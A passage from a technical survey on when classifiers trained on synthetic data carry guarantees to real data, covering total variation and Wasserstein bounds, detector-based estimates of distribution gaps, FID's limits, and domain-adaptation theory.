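Earlier proofs bounded the Kullback-Leibler divergence and then converted that bound to total variation with Pinsker's inequality, ε ≤ √(KL/2). Once the divergence exceeds 2, the converted bound exceeds 1, the largest value total variation can take. *When Diffusion Model Can Ignore Dimension* (2026) gives this as a reason why total variation may not explain how well diffusion models work in practice. Li and Yan track total variation directly from step to step, which improves the discretisation error from order √(d/T) to order d/T. Their result covers samplers that add fresh noise at each step. For deterministic samplers such as DDIM, they cite a counterexample in which accurate scores alone do not make ε small.

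This theorem does not directly give the ε in the risk bound, because it compares G with a very slightly noised version of P. If the real images lie on a lower-dimensional set, any amount of Gaussian noise moves them off it, and the distance from P to its noised version is 1. Adding Gaussian noise of the same size to each real input before classifying it avoids this problem, because the inputs then follow the noised distribution that the theorem covers.

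The other gap comes from guidance, in which practitioners exaggerate the difference between the score for the requested class and the score for images in general so that images match their labels more clearly. Mirafzali and Marinescu explain that the resulting samples do not follow the class's true distribution. In mixtures of Gaussians, guidance makes the classes easier to tell apart and the samples less diverse, although the distortion vanishes in some very high-dimensional cases. A guided sampler therefore has a score error even if the network has learned both scores perfectly.

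### Fewer dimensions than pixels

Real images may vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests. A thousand photographs of one papaya under a moving lamp each contain 3,072 numbers, but they differ only in the position of the lamp. Li and Yan define a set of possible inputs as having intrinsic dimension k if the number of balls of radius r needed to cover it grows roughly as (1/r)^k as r shrinks. In their second theorem, k replaces d in the discretisation error if the sampler uses one particular set of coefficients.

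*Diffusion Models Adapt to Low-Dimensional Structure Under Flexible Coefficient Choices* (Cai, Jiao and Li, 2026) extends this to a broad family of samplers, including the original DDPM. It shows that about k/ε steps suffice, up to logarithmic factors, if the scores are accurate and the inputs are bounded. These factors are large. With k = 10 and T = 1,000, k/T is 0.01, but multiplying by log³T, as in Li and Yan's theorem, gives 3.3. With C = 1, reducing the discretisation error to 0.05 would take more than 400,000 steps. The theorems show why the number of pixels need not matter, but they do not guarantee a small ε for any sampler used in practice.

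The number of real examples needed to learn the scores can also depend on k, though these results measure the error in Wasserstein distance. Wu and Cai assume that the inputs lie exactly on a finite collection of flat subspaces, each with at most k dimensions, and that extreme values are rare within each one. They do not require a smooth density, and the classes may be far apart. The Wasserstein distance between P and G then falls as n^(−1/k) for k of at least 2, up to logarithmic factors. They construct their score estimator for the proof and do not claim the same rate for neural networks.

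Chakraborty, Berthet and Bartlett (2026) analyse neural networks in *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data*. They assume only a limit on how heavy the tails of P are and a suitable choice of network size, training procedure and step schedule, so P needs neither subspaces nor a smooth density. The rate is n^(−1/d*), where d* is a version of the Wasserstein dimension, which depends on where P puts its mass as well as the shape of its support. *Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) applies this notion of dimension to flow matching, in which a model learns a velocity field that carries noise to data.

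These rates are slow unless the dimension is very small. At k = 10, halving the Wasserstein distance takes about 1,000 times as many real examples. The rates don't bound ε either. According to the flow-matching analysis, the Wasserstein dimension also controls how quickly a set of n real examples approaches P. A model that only returned its training examples would therefore achieve the same kind of rate with ε = 1.

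### What a detector can prove

Suppose that a detector receives equal numbers of real and synthetic examples and has to say which are which. Let A be the set of examples that it calls synthetic. It is right about a synthetic example with probability G(A) and about a real one with probability 1 − P(A), so its accuracy is

1/2 + (G(A) − P(A))/2

The difference G(A) − P(A) cannot exceed ε, because ε is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event. If R is the detector's error rate, then

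ε ≥ 1 − 2R

A detector accuracy of 95% on balanced data therefore gives ε ≥ 0.9. The best possible detector calls an example synthetic whenever it is more probable under G than under P, and this detector achieves equality. Kua and Song's comparison of a classifier's error on real and synthetic test images applies the same principle to a different event, the classifier making an error.

The accuracy must be measured on examples the detector did not train on. With 10,000 of them, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence, so a measured accuracy of 95% gives ε ≥ 0.87. Most detectors look only at the input, so this is a lower bound on the difference between the inputs alone. Wrong labels can make the true ε larger.

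A detector's poor performance doesn't show that synthetic samples are close to real ones, because the detector itself may be bad. A program that calls every image real is right half of the time however crude the synthetic images are, and its 50% accuracy gives only the trivial bound ε ≥ 0. Even an excellent detector can miss a gap that matters. If the generative model's only flaw is that it omits overripe papayas, which make up 5% of real ones, no detector can exceed 52.5% accuracy. Distinguishing that accuracy from guessing takes about 1,600 test examples, yet a classifier trained on the synthetic data could be wrong about every overripe papaya.

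Researchers often report a detector's AUROC, which is the probability that it gives a random synthetic example a higher score than a random real one. At any false-alarm rate a, the detector catches at most a share a + ε of the synthetic examples. The AUROC is therefore at most 1 − (1 − ε)²/2, which gives

ε ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC))

An AUROC of 0.95, for example, implies that ε is at least 0.68.

### Estimating ε with a trained detector

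In *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024) turn the lower bound into an estimator. They train a detector with risk R and estimate ε as 1 − 2R. This estimate is too low by exactly twice the detector's excess risk over the best possible detector, so its accuracy depends on choosing a hypothesis class that contains a nearly optimal detector.

If both distributions are Gaussian, such a class is easy to find, because the best detector depends only on the input's coordinates, their squares and the products of pairs of coordinates. Tao and colleagues fit a logistic function of these features and prove that the expected shortfall approaches zero as the sample grows. For two one-dimensional Gaussians with means μ and −μ and equal spread, the shortfall is of order μ^(−1/3)·(log n/n)^(2/3). Ignoring the constant, this is about 0.01 for μ = 1 and n = 10,000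 examples of each kind. The estimate improves as the distributions move apart. Similar features work for other standard families, such as gamma and beta distributions, but the user has to know the family in advance.

In simulations with Gaussian data, the average error of Tao and colleagues' estimator was 0.002 or 0.003 in every dimension from 2 to 12. The error of an estimator that first fits the two densities grew from 0.008 in two dimensions to 0.115 in eight. When Tao and colleagues added heavy noise to the data, their estimator's error rose to 0.49, as one would expect, because it can measure only the differences that the noise doesn't hide.

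They also trained generative adversarial networks on the MNIST digits for 100, 300 and 500 epochs (passes through the data). They reduced each image to between 20 and 50 numbers before applying the estimator, and treated the results as Gaussian. In all four versions of this reduction, the estimate fell as training went on, which matches the visible improvement in the images. But its size varied greatly between versions. For the network trained for 500 epochs, it was about 0.15 with 20 numbers from a pretrained image network and 0.54 with 35 from a random projection. The reduction can hide differences between real and synthetic images but cannot create them, so if the detectors' errors come from fresh images, each estimate is a lower bound and 0.54 is the most informative. The method is better suited to ranking generative models than to measuring ε.

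### Detectors on recent images and text

Detectors of AI-generated images do much worse on new generative models than on old ones. *DailyBench* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares results on GenImage, a collection whose newest generator dates from 2022, with those on seven text-to-image models released since 2024, including GPT-Image 2 and Nano Banana 2. Several detectors with over 90% accuracy on GenImage were close to chance on the newer images. Many of the detectors improved after training on images from one recent model, so at least part of the drop reflects what they had trained on, and the drop does not mean that ε has fallen.

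Compression is another common problem, since websites recompress uploaded images. *TextRich* (2026) tests detectors on GPT-Image 2 images that contain text. JPEG compression reduced the share of these images that the best detector caught to nearly zero in all six categories. Other detectors do much better on compressed images. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) describes one called SaySee, which corrects its scores for the effects that processing has on real images. When both the real and the generated images were compressed to JPEG quality 75, its average AUROC was 0.976 with one underlying image model and 0.954 with another.

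For text, the equivalent test is paraphrasing. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) set nine detectors to flag 1% of human documents each, then ran the machine-written documents through a paraphrasing program called DIPPER. All nine caught fewer documents afterwards, but the best, Binoculars, lost little. *ARB* (2026) cites a larger drop, of 12 to 13 points in accuracy, when detectors that were almost perfect on unaltered ChatGPT answers were tested on translated, summarised or paraphrased versions. This drop reduces the lower bound on ε by about 25 points.

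The table gives the main results as lower bounds. For the text detectors, the bound is the share of machine-written documents they catch minus their 1% false-alarm rate.

| Test | Result | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|
| GenImage, several detectors (Jiang and colleagues) | 91–96% accuracy | 0.82–0.92 |
| Seven newer image generators, same detectors | 52–79% accuracy | 0.04–0.58 |
| Same newer images, Jiang and colleagues' own detector | 80% accuracy | 0.60 |
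| Real and generated images, all compressed, SaySee | AUROC 0.954 and 0.976 | 0.70 and 0.78 |
| Machine text, Binoculars (Shill and Nandi) | 74% caught | 0.73 |
| Same text after paraphrase, Binoculars | 68% caught | 0.67 |
| Same paraphrased text, a simple likelihood score | 6% caught | 0.05 |

The last two rows cover the same documents, but only the stronger detector shows that their distribution is far from that of human writing, so the highest bound is the one to use. For most of these images and texts it is above 0.5, which makes the 2ε limit on excess risk greater than 1 and therefore uninformative. Each bound applies only to the mix of topics and generators in its test, so part of ε may come from differences in subject matter.

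### Why FID does not estimate ε

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) neither estimates ε nor bounds it. To compute FID, one passes real and generated images through a neural network that turns each image into a list of features, usually 2,048 numbers. One then finds the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of each set of features and calculates

FID = ‖μ_P − μ_G‖² + Tr(Σ_P + Σ_G − 2(Σ_P Σ_G)^(1/2))

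where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. This would be a squared Wasserstein distance, in the version that averages squared distances, if the features were Gaussian.

Since FID uses only means and covariances, very different distributions can have an FID of zero. For example, a single feature could follow a standard normal distribution for real images and equal 1 or −1 with equal probability for generated ones. Both distributions have mean 0 and variance 1, so FID is 0, but ε is 1.

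Even when the features are Gaussian, FID does not determine ε. If the two means are 0.1 apart and both standard deviations are 1, FID is 0.01 and ε is about 0.04. If both standard deviations are 0.01 instead, FID is still 0.01, but the distributions hardly overlap and ε is almost 1. FID also ignores the labels, which is why it did not detect the incorrect ones in Peng and Jin's experiment.

FID also varies with the sample of images. Chakraborty and colleagues used it to test whether intrinsic dimension affects how well a diffusion model learns. They produced training images with another generator, BigGAN, varying only 10 or 100 of its 128 input coordinates, and trained diffusion models on 1,000 to 10,000 of these images. FID was consistently lower when only 10 coordinates varied. They repeated each measurement ten times because they compared only 256 generated images with 256 real ones, far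 too few to estimate a covariance matrix with 2,048 rows. The result agrees with their theory, but images also differ less from one another when only 10 coordinates vary, which may lower FID by itself.

### Traces that do not matter to the classifier

A detector can tell real samples from synthetic ones by differences unrelated to the label. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports an extreme case in a collection of real and StyleGAN-generated faces. All of the real images shared one JPEG quantisation table, a set of numbers in the file header that controls the rounding of pixel data, and all of the synthetic images shared another. A program can separate real from synthetic images perfectly by reading the header alone, so ε is 1 for these files, even though a classifier that sorts faces by age from the pixels never reads the header.

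GenImage has a similar flaw, because its real and generated images differ in file format. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found that one detector's AUROC rose under heavy JPEG compression, which would normally be expected to lower it. Giving every image the same encoding cut the rise from 0.022 to 0.011. Almost all of the remaining rise came from BigGAN images, which are enlarged from low resolution and react unusually to compression. With the same encoding throughout, a related detector's AUROC fell under compression from 0.835 to 0.775. High accuracy on GenImage may therefore partly reflect file formats.

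Pixel differences can also be large in total variation but trivial for the task. Suppose that each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image carries independent Gaussian noise, and that the generative model makes every value brighter by a twentieth of the noise's standard deviation. Nobody would see the change, but a detector that combines the evidence from all 3,072 values can tell real images from synthetic ones with 92% accuracy, so ε is 0.83. The error of a classifier that uses only one of these values can differ by at most 0.02 between real and synthetic images. The inequality with ε allows for the worst event, which few classifiers depend on. Copied training examples likewise do little harm to the classifier, even though ε = 1.

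Processing real and synthetic images in the same way, in both training and use, can remove some irrelevant traces. For example, re-encoding every file in one format removes differences in their headers. Because the classifier then receives only processed images, the risk bound holds with the total variation distance between the processed distributions. This distance cannot exceed the original ε, because any event defined on the processed images is also an event on the originals. The SaySee results suggest that a common JPEG compression still leaves a distance of about 0.7 or more on average, but they do not show whether the remaining differences affect the label. Stronger processing would reduce the distance further, but it could also erase details that the classifier needs, such as the texture of a skin lesion.

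## When does a guarantee survive a large gap?

Most of the events that ε covers are unrelated to a classifier's mistakes. Some bounds replace ε with a smaller quantity that counts only the differences that could affect a classifier's predictions. Each bound has its own conditions, and synthetic data meets some of them more easily than others.

### Counting only disagreements

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives two reasons to avoid total variation. Nobody can estimate total variation accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it covers every event, although a classifier from a limited class can err only on certain sets of inputs. The paper instead compares P and G only on sets of inputs where two classifiers in the hypothesis class F disagree. Let D be the largest difference between the probabilities that P and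 G give to any such set. D is never larger than ε. The paper works with 2D, which it calls the HΔH-divergence.

Their bound also contains the joint error λ, which is the lowest value of R_P(f) + R_G(f) that any single classifier in F achieves. Under the 0-1 loss, every f in F satisfies

R_P(f) ≤ R_G(f) + D + λ

To prove this, let f* be the classifier that achieves λ. Whenever f is wrong on a real example, either f* is wrong too or the two disagree. So R_P(f) is at most R_P(f*) plus the probability under P that f and f* disagree. Replacing P with G changes that probability by at most D. Under G, f and f* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens with probability at most R_G(f) + R_G(f*). Since R_P(f*) + R_G(f*) = λ, R_P(f) is at most R_G(f) + D + λ.

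D can be far smaller than ε. For the slightly brightened colour images, ε was 0.83. If every classifier in F uses only one of an image's 3,072 values, any disagreement between two classifiers depends on at most two values, so D is at most 0.03.

As with ε, we can estimate D by training a detector on unlabelled real and synthetic inputs. The detector must come from a restricted class, where each detector flags the inputs on which a particular pair of classifiers disagrees. If the best detector in this class has error R on balanced data, then D = 1 − 2R. The theorem adds a wide margin for sampling error. For a class of VC dimension 4, the margin is 0.36 with 10,000 inputs of each kind and 0.04 with a million.

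The joint error λ is harder to deal with because it depends on real labels. D compares only inputs, so every labelling fault counts towards λ. Suppose a tenth of the papayas are overripe and not tasty, but the generative model labels them "tasty". Every classifier is then wrong about them under either P or G, so λ is at least 0.1. Ben-David and colleagues treat a small λ as necessary for learning from another distribution. When λ, D and the synthetic error are all small, the guarantee survives a large ε.

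### A bound for one trained network

For neural networks, D is usually close to its maximum of 1, and *G2R Bound* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why. A flexible class of networks contains both a good detector of synthetic images and the constant classifier that gives every image the same label. These two disagree on exactly the images that the detector flags, which are nearly all of the synthetic images and hardly any of the real ones. The right-hand side of the inequality is then about 1 or more, so it puts no useful limit on the error rate.

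The proof, however, uses the disagreement between f and f* and no other pair. Chang and colleagues therefore replace D with

|P(f ≠ f*) − G(f ≠ f*)|

where f is the network that training actually produced. The resulting G2R (GAN-to-real) bound needs no further condition on F, and it is never looser than the bound with D.

The difficulty is that f* depends on real labels. Chang and colleagues approximate it by training a second network on 50,000 real and 50,000 synthetic images together, then measure errors and disagreements on 10,000 held-out images of each kind. But 10,000 labeled, held-out real images are enough to measure R_P(f) directly, to within a percentage point or two, and the G2R bound is never lower than R_P(f). The bound therefore adds little as a guarantee, but it is more useful for diagnosis because it separates faults in the synthetic inputs from faults in the labels.

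Chang and colleagues varied these two faults on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). When they trained the generative adversarial network (GAN) for longer, both the disagreement term and the classifier's real error fell. When they instead trained the GAN with more weight on producing the requested class, both λ and the real error fell, while the disagreement term showed no relation to the error. The real error never exceeded the G2R estimate in any of these tests. The version with D often did not track the real error, because D stayed too high.

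### When synthetic inputs need not match

Xu and colleagues compare the best classifier in F under G with the best classifier in F under P, and ask when the two have the same real risk. Their answer for two labels has two conditions:

- F contains the Bayes classifier for the real distribution.
- At every input, the label that is more likely under P is also the more likely one under G.

According to their corollary, these conditions are enough for any distribution of the synthetic inputs. In one of their examples, inputs lie between −1 and 1, and in both the real and synthetic data the label is positive with probability 0.8 when the input is above zero and 0.2 when it is below. If 95% of the real inputs but only 5% of the synthetic ones are above zero, ε is 0.9. Predicting the label from the sign of the input is still the best rule under both distributions, with an error of 0.2 under each,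 so the synthetic data leads to the right classifier.

The labels need not be accurate either, as long as the label probability stays on the correct side of one half. If 90% of real soft papayas are tasty and the generative model labels only 60% of its soft papayas "tasty", the best guess for a soft papaya is still "tasty".

Matching inputs become important when F does not contain the Bayes classifier. If the true boundary between two classes is a curve and F contains only straight lines, the best line fits only part of the curve well, and which part depends on where the inputs are. In the general bound that Xu and colleagues prove, the error in the synthetic label probabilities is multiplied by the probability that the best classifiers in F differ from the Bayes classifiers. Small label errors therefore don't affect the bound if F is rich enough, but they begin to weaken it as F becomes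 more restricted.

A data holder who releases synthetic records usually can't know which classifiers other people will train on them, so Xu and colleagues also bound the worst loss over all hypothesis classes. That bound again contains twice the total variation distance between the real and synthetic inputs, plus terms for errors in the label rule. A tighter bound therefore depends on knowing the hypothesis class F.

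The corollary also needs an unstated condition, that G gives some probability to every region that has probability under P. If the generative model never produces overripe papayas and F contains every classifier, both stated conditions hold, but a classifier that is wrong about every overripe papaya does as well under G as the Bayes classifier. As long as the unstated condition holds, as it does in the example with inputs between −1 and 1, the inputs may follow almost any distribution.

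### What the synthetic distribution covers

Odunlami and colleagues build their analysis on this condition, for two labels and a shared label rule. By a standard theorem of measure theory, P splits in exactly one way into a part that G covers and a part in a region that G misses. On the covered part, the density ratio w(x) is the probability density of x under P divided by its density under G. If 10% of real papayas are overripe and 5% of synthetic ones are, then w is 2 for overripe papayas.

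If there is no missed region and w never exceeds some number K, training on synthetic data works in the same way as training on real data. Their Theorem 3 states that, with high probability, the trained network's error under P exceeds the Bayes error by at most a constant times

√(K · (a + r))

Apart from the factor √K, this is their bound for matched distributions. Here a is the shortfall of the best network in the class, and r is the term that shrinks as 1/√m.

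Two synthetic distributions can have nearly the same ε even though only one meets the condition on w. Suppose that overripe papayas make up 10% of the real ones and 0.1% of the synthetic ones. Then ε is about 0.099 and K is 100, and with enough synthetic data the classifier learns what overripe papayas taste like. If the generative model produces no overripe papayas, ε rises only to 0.1, but K is infinite and no amount of synthetic data helps. The factor √K overstates the data needed in the first case. It multiplies the bound by 10, and since the bound falls as m^(−1/4) when a is zero, offsetting this takes 10,000 times as many examples, although a synthetic sample 100 times as large as a real one would contain as many overripe papayas.

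A weaker version of the theorem allows w to be unbounded, as long as the average of w^s under G is finite for some s greater than 1, but its bound shrinks more slowly. For s = 2, the bound falls as m^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as much data instead of 16 times. Requiring a finite average for s = 2 is equivalent to requiring a finite chi-squared divergence. This divergence is in the opposite direction to Xia and Klusowski's, so it becomes infinite when the generative model misses possible inputs.

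Odunlami and colleagues tested the covered case with points in the plane. The real inputs were uniform on a ring, and the synthetic ones were uniform on a disk that contained the ring. They trained small networks on real or synthetic points, with 100 random seeds each, and tested all of them on real points. The median errors fell at a similar rate, slightly faster for the real data. The larger difference was that, with few training points, results from synthetic data varied much more between runs, because a small sample from the disk may by chance include very few points on the ring. They advise generating far more synthetic examples than one would collect real ones.

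### What no synthetic test can detect

In a missed region, the synthetic data contains no information about the labels. Theorem 4 of Odunlami and colleagues shows how large the resulting error can be. The theorem uses a target classifier that agrees with the Bayes classifier everywhere except in the missed region, where it always predicts the less likely label. If some classifier f in F differs from this target with probability at most t under each of P and G, then the error of f under G is within t of the Bayes error, but its error in the missed region is within t of the worst that any classifier could do.

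If P lies entirely in the missed region, the error of f under P is at least 1 − t minus the Bayes error (Corollary 5). So when perfect classification is possible, f can be almost always right on synthetic data but almost always wrong on real data. For this to happen, F only has to come close to the one target, not approximate every function.

No test on synthetic data can detect such a classifier. The target and the Bayes classifier differ only on inputs that G produces with probability zero, so they make the same predictions and get the same accuracy, loss and other scores on a synthetic sample of any size, even an infinite one. Cross-validation, early stopping and a held-out synthetic test set all compare predictions on synthetic inputs, so they cannot distinguish the two. A small Wasserstein distance between P and G would not help either, because it does not require them to overlap.

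A better algorithm cannot solve the problem either. Two islands might differ only in whether their overripe papayas are tasty. A generative model that never produces overripe papayas gives the same synthetic data on both. Any algorithm run on this data returns the same classifier for both islands, and that classifier is wrong about the overripe papayas on at least one.

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove general results of this kind for every algorithm that sees labelled training data and unlabelled real inputs but no labelled real examples. Even when the training and real data share a label rule, such an algorithm can fail if the inputs differ too much or if F contains no classifier with low error under both distributions. Either problem can cause failure without the other.

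The usual correction for covariate shift weights each training example according to w, so that the training set resembles the real inputs. Ben David and colleagues show that this correction can't be trusted in general. They describe pairs of tasks that look identical in the data available for training, but reweighting greatly improves the classifier in one task and makes it much worse in the other.

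### Does ordinary training find the bad classifier?

Theorem 4 proves that F contains a bad classifier, which rules out any guarantee that covers every classifier in F and relies only on the synthetic error. It does not give the probability that a training run will return a bad classifier. Many classifiers fit the synthetic data equally well, and which one a run returns depends on the network's architecture, its starting weights and the optimisation algorithm.

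Odunlami and colleagues looked at both ordinary runs and worst cases. In one experiment, real and synthetic points started out uniform on the same disk, with a straight line separating the two classes. They moved the synthetic disk in steps and retrained after each one. When they moved it across the line, one class disappeared from the training set, and the error on real data jumped from near the Bayes error to the level of random guessing. At a shift of about 0.225, the best runs were still at the Bayes error, while the worst had already reached the level of random guessing. When they moved the disk along the line instead, both classes remained in the training set, and the typical error stayed well below random guessing even after the disks no longer overlapped, though the error still varied greatly between runs.

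So ordinary training can fail without anyone designing it to, depending on where the missed region lies relative to the boundary between the classes. In these runs, it did at worst about as badly as guessing, which is wrong half of the time, while the bad classifier of Corollary 5 is wrong nearly always. To produce that classifier, Odunlami and colleagues had to add real points with inverted labels to the training set. With the disks fully separated, its error was within 0.17 percentage points of the Bayes error on synthetic points and within 0.16 points of the worst possible error on real ones.

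They repeated the construction with photographs, using 10,400 real images of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear from ImageNet, a large labelled photo collection. A vision-language model described each image, and four image generators drew new images from the descriptions. FLUX.2 [dev], Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each reproduced the whole set, while HunyuanImage 3.0, which takes a lot of compute to run, reproduced only 1,000 images, for a total of 32,200 synthetic images. Because each synthetic image has a real counterpart with the same content, differences in subject matter should have only a small effect.

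P lies entirely in a missed region exactly when some detector can tell real inputs from synthetic ones without error. Odunlami and colleagues therefore trained a detector on top of V-JEPA, an image and video model whose training data did not include ImageNet. The detector separated real images from these generators' images almost perfectly, although many of the synthetic images look like photographs.

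Odunlami and colleagues provide stronger evidence with a classifier built to fail, which they trained on synthetic images with correct labels and real images with inverted ones. Its error was 99.25% on real images and at most 0.5% on synthetic ones. If G covered P well, the correct and inverted labels would conflict on similar images, and no classifier could fit both as the samples grew. Since the two errors differ by almost 99 percentage points, the risk-transfer inequality gives an ε of at least about 0.98, apart from sampling error. Like the detector, though, this classifier may rely on traces that have nothing to do with cats or bears. A large missed region makes failure possible, but it doesn't make failure likely.

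To see what usually happens, they trained 90 networks from 14 families on synthetic images only. The families ranged from simple multilayer perceptrons to convolutional networks and vision transformers, and each network's depth, width and other settings were chosen randomly. For each generator, the networks' errors on synthetic and real test images were strongly correlated. The correlation was strongest for Qwen-Image, where a straight line predicted 92% of the variation in one error from the other (r² = 0.92).

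A high r² means that networks with a lower synthetic error tend to have a lower real error, but the two errors can still be far apart. A straight line fits equally well if every real error is 20 points higher than its synthetic counterpart. The wide range of architectures also makes a high r² easier to reach, since weak networks do badly on both kinds of image. The correlation may be lower among the few best networks, which are the ones someone choosing a model needs to compare. This agrees with another result of Xu and colleagues, who prove that synthetic data can rank two hypothesis classes correctly even when it trains both poorly, if the difference between them is large enough to outweigh the mismatch.

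Odunlami and colleagues say that bad classifiers like theirs would almost certainly never arise in a normal training run. They attribute the correlation to the inductive biases of neural networks, the tendency of architectures and training algorithms to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Why these biases help so much is an open question, and proving a guarantee for ordinary training would require an answer. Without such a guarantee, the correlation is only an observation about 90 networks, four generators and eight kinds of animal.

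### How smoothness restores a bound

The bad classifier has to be right on synthetic inputs and wrong on real ones that may be very close by. Limiting how fast a classifier can change rules this out. Theorem 7 of Odunlami and colleagues does so with three assumptions. First, the network's score for each input, which is positive for one label and negative for the other, changes by at most L per unit of distance. Second, the log-odds of the true label, the logarithm of the odds of one label against the other, change by at most L* per unit of distance. Third, neither label is ever certain, so the log-odds are finite.

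Take a synthetic input at which the network agrees with the Bayes classifier. If the score there is 2 and L is 4, the score can't reach zero within a distance of 0.5, so the network's prediction stays the same. If the true log-odds are 1 and L* is also 4, the Bayes classifier's prediction stays the same within 0.25. Within the smaller distance, 0.25, the network therefore agrees with the Bayes classifier on every input, real or synthetic. Now draw such a ball around each synthetic input where the two agree. The theorem states that

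error under P − Bayes error ≤ the probability that a real input lies outside all the balls

This bound can be small even when ε is 1 and the missed region includes every real input, because real inputs only have to lie near synthetic ones. The scores determine how near they must be. Close to the boundary between the classes, both scores approach zero and the balls shrink, so some real inputs there always fall outside them.

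Odunlami and colleagues tested the theorem with synthetic points on a disk of radius 1 and real points on a thin ring around it, between radius 1 and 1.1. The true log-odds rise by 4 per unit of height until they level off. Suppose a network's score equals the true log-odds everywhere on the disk. If L is 4, a short calculation shows that at most about 3% of the real points lie outside the balls. If L is 64, the score could change much faster beyond the disk, and about two thirds of the real points lie outside the balls. The scores on the synthetic points are the same in both cases, so the difference in the guarantee comes entirely from the limit on L. In the experiment, Odunlami and colleagues enforced such limits during training and searched for the worst network that still did well on the disk.

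The theorem would be much harder to apply to photographs, because the balls depend on the true log-odds, which nobody knows, and ordinary training does not bound L.

### Why a small Wasserstein distance is not enough by itself

Whether a bound in terms of the Wasserstein distance W holds also depends on the smoothness of the loss. Real and synthetic examples can be paired so that the two in each pair are W apart on average. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, the losses in a pair differ by at most L times the distance between the examples, so the average losses under P and G differ by at most L·W. The mixture bound in *On the Reliability of Generative Augmentation* multiplies this by the synthetic share c, giving c·L·W. For the excess risk of the trained classifier, the paper states this term once, but its proof adds it twice, as in the 2ε bound, so the correct term is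 2c·L·W.

The bound gives no guarantee unless L is limited. For example, if the real inputs lie on one line segment and the synthetic inputs lie on a parallel copy 0.001 away, W is 0.001. A classifier can still score +1 on one segment and −1 on the other if its slope reaches 2,000. If the slope is at most 100, the score changes by at most 0.1 between the segments, so a score of +1 stays at or above 0.9 and the prediction does not change. The 0-1 loss has no limit on its slope, so the argument needs a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy.

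A low limit allows only very smooth networks, which may not include a good classifier. Odunlami and colleagues prove a version for the error rate in which the excess over the Bayes error is at most a constant times √(a + r + L·W), where L now combines the slopes of the network and of the label rule. Lowering L reduces the last term but raises a, so an intermediate limit may be best. The square root also loosens the bound when the terms are small. With L = 10 and W = 0.001, L·W is only 0.01, but it alone makes the bound at least 0.1 times the constant. Odunlami and colleagues recommend the bound with the balls instead.

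Experiments in *On the Reliability of Generative Augmentation* show that a smaller W may do little to improve a classifier in practice. The paper compares two conditional GANs, one of them trained to minimise W, on records of credit card customers and of forest plots. On the credit card data, the GAN trained to minimise W reduced it from about 27,400 to 3,700, but the classifiers' macro-F1 score, which gives every class equal weight, was about 0.67 with either GAN. On the forest data, the same GAN had the smaller W but the lower macro-F1 at every amount of synthetic data.

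Two features of the study limit what we can conclude from this. Distances in the thousands suggest that a few columns with large numbers, such as sums of money, dominate W, regardless of their importance for the label. The paper also reports no significant difference between the two GANs in a test over three random seeds, but with three pairs that test cannot give a p-value below 0.25. The results do agree with the theory in one respect, since a smaller W lowers an upper limit on the harm, and the actual harm may be far below that limit for both GANs.

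### Too wide is safer than too narrow

Total variation, D and the Wasserstein distance are symmetric in P and G, but the effect of a gap on a classifier is not. Suppose one generative model leaves out the overripe papayas, which make up a tenth of the real ones, while a tenth of another model's output is green papayas that never grow on the island. Both have ε = 0.1. The green papayas waste a tenth of the sample, but a sufficiently flexible classifier can learn to label them as well as the others. Leaving out the overripe ones can add 0.1 to the error, however many examples the model generates.

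Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, measure this asymmetry with a number γ, the transfer exponent. Draw a ball of radius r around a typical real input, where r is a fraction of the width of the whole input space. The exponent is the smallest γ for which

G(ball) ≥ C · P(ball) · r^γ

holds for some constant C, at every such input and every radius. If the density ratio w is bounded, γ is 0. If some real inputs have no synthetic inputs anywhere near them, γ is infinite.

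Between these extremes, γ can describe cases where ε is 1. Suppose synthetic inputs fill a cube evenly and real inputs lie on a plane through it. The plane has probability zero under G, so every real input lies in the missed region. Kpotufe and Martinet point out that even for linear classifiers, the bounds based on disagreements then allow an error of one half or more. But each real input has synthetic neighbours arbitrarily close to it, and γ is only 1, the difference between the three dimensions of the cube and the two of the plane.

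They prove how quickly a classifier can learn under these conditions. Assume that real and synthetic data share a label rule, that the probability of each label changes at a limited rate, and that the real inputs spread fairly evenly over a set of dimension d. With m synthetic examples and no real ones, the error above the Bayes error can fall as

m^(−1/(2 + d + γ))

A simple vote among the nearest training examples achieves this rate. No method can improve on it by more than a constant factor across all such problems, even if it knows both input distributions exactly. For d = 2, halving the error takes 16 times as much synthetic data when γ is 0, 32 times as much when γ is 1, and 256 times as much when γ is 4. By the same theory, ignoring constants, a million synthetic examples give about the same error as 63,000 real ones at γ = 1 and only 1,000 at γ = 4.

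This is consistent with Theorem 4 of Odunlami and colleagues. A sufficiently rich class contains a classifier that is right throughout the cube and wrong on the plane. But the voting method never returns that classifier, because it labels each point on the plane according to the synthetic points on either side. Since the label probabilities change gradually, the labels of those neighbours are usually right for the point on the plane too. The guarantee comes from a smooth label rule together with an algorithm that relies on that smoothness.

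If P and G trade places, the synthetic inputs lie on the plane and the real ones fill the cube. Almost every real input is then some distance from the nearest synthetic one, γ is infinite, and more synthetic data brings almost no benefit. This direction is the more worrying one for image generators, because Odunlami and colleagues expect images from GANs and variational autoencoders to have low dimension, and diffusion models lose diversity through guidance. A generator that spreads its output a little too widely has a better chance of supporting a guarantee, even if its images look worse.

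## What happens when synthetic data replaces real data?

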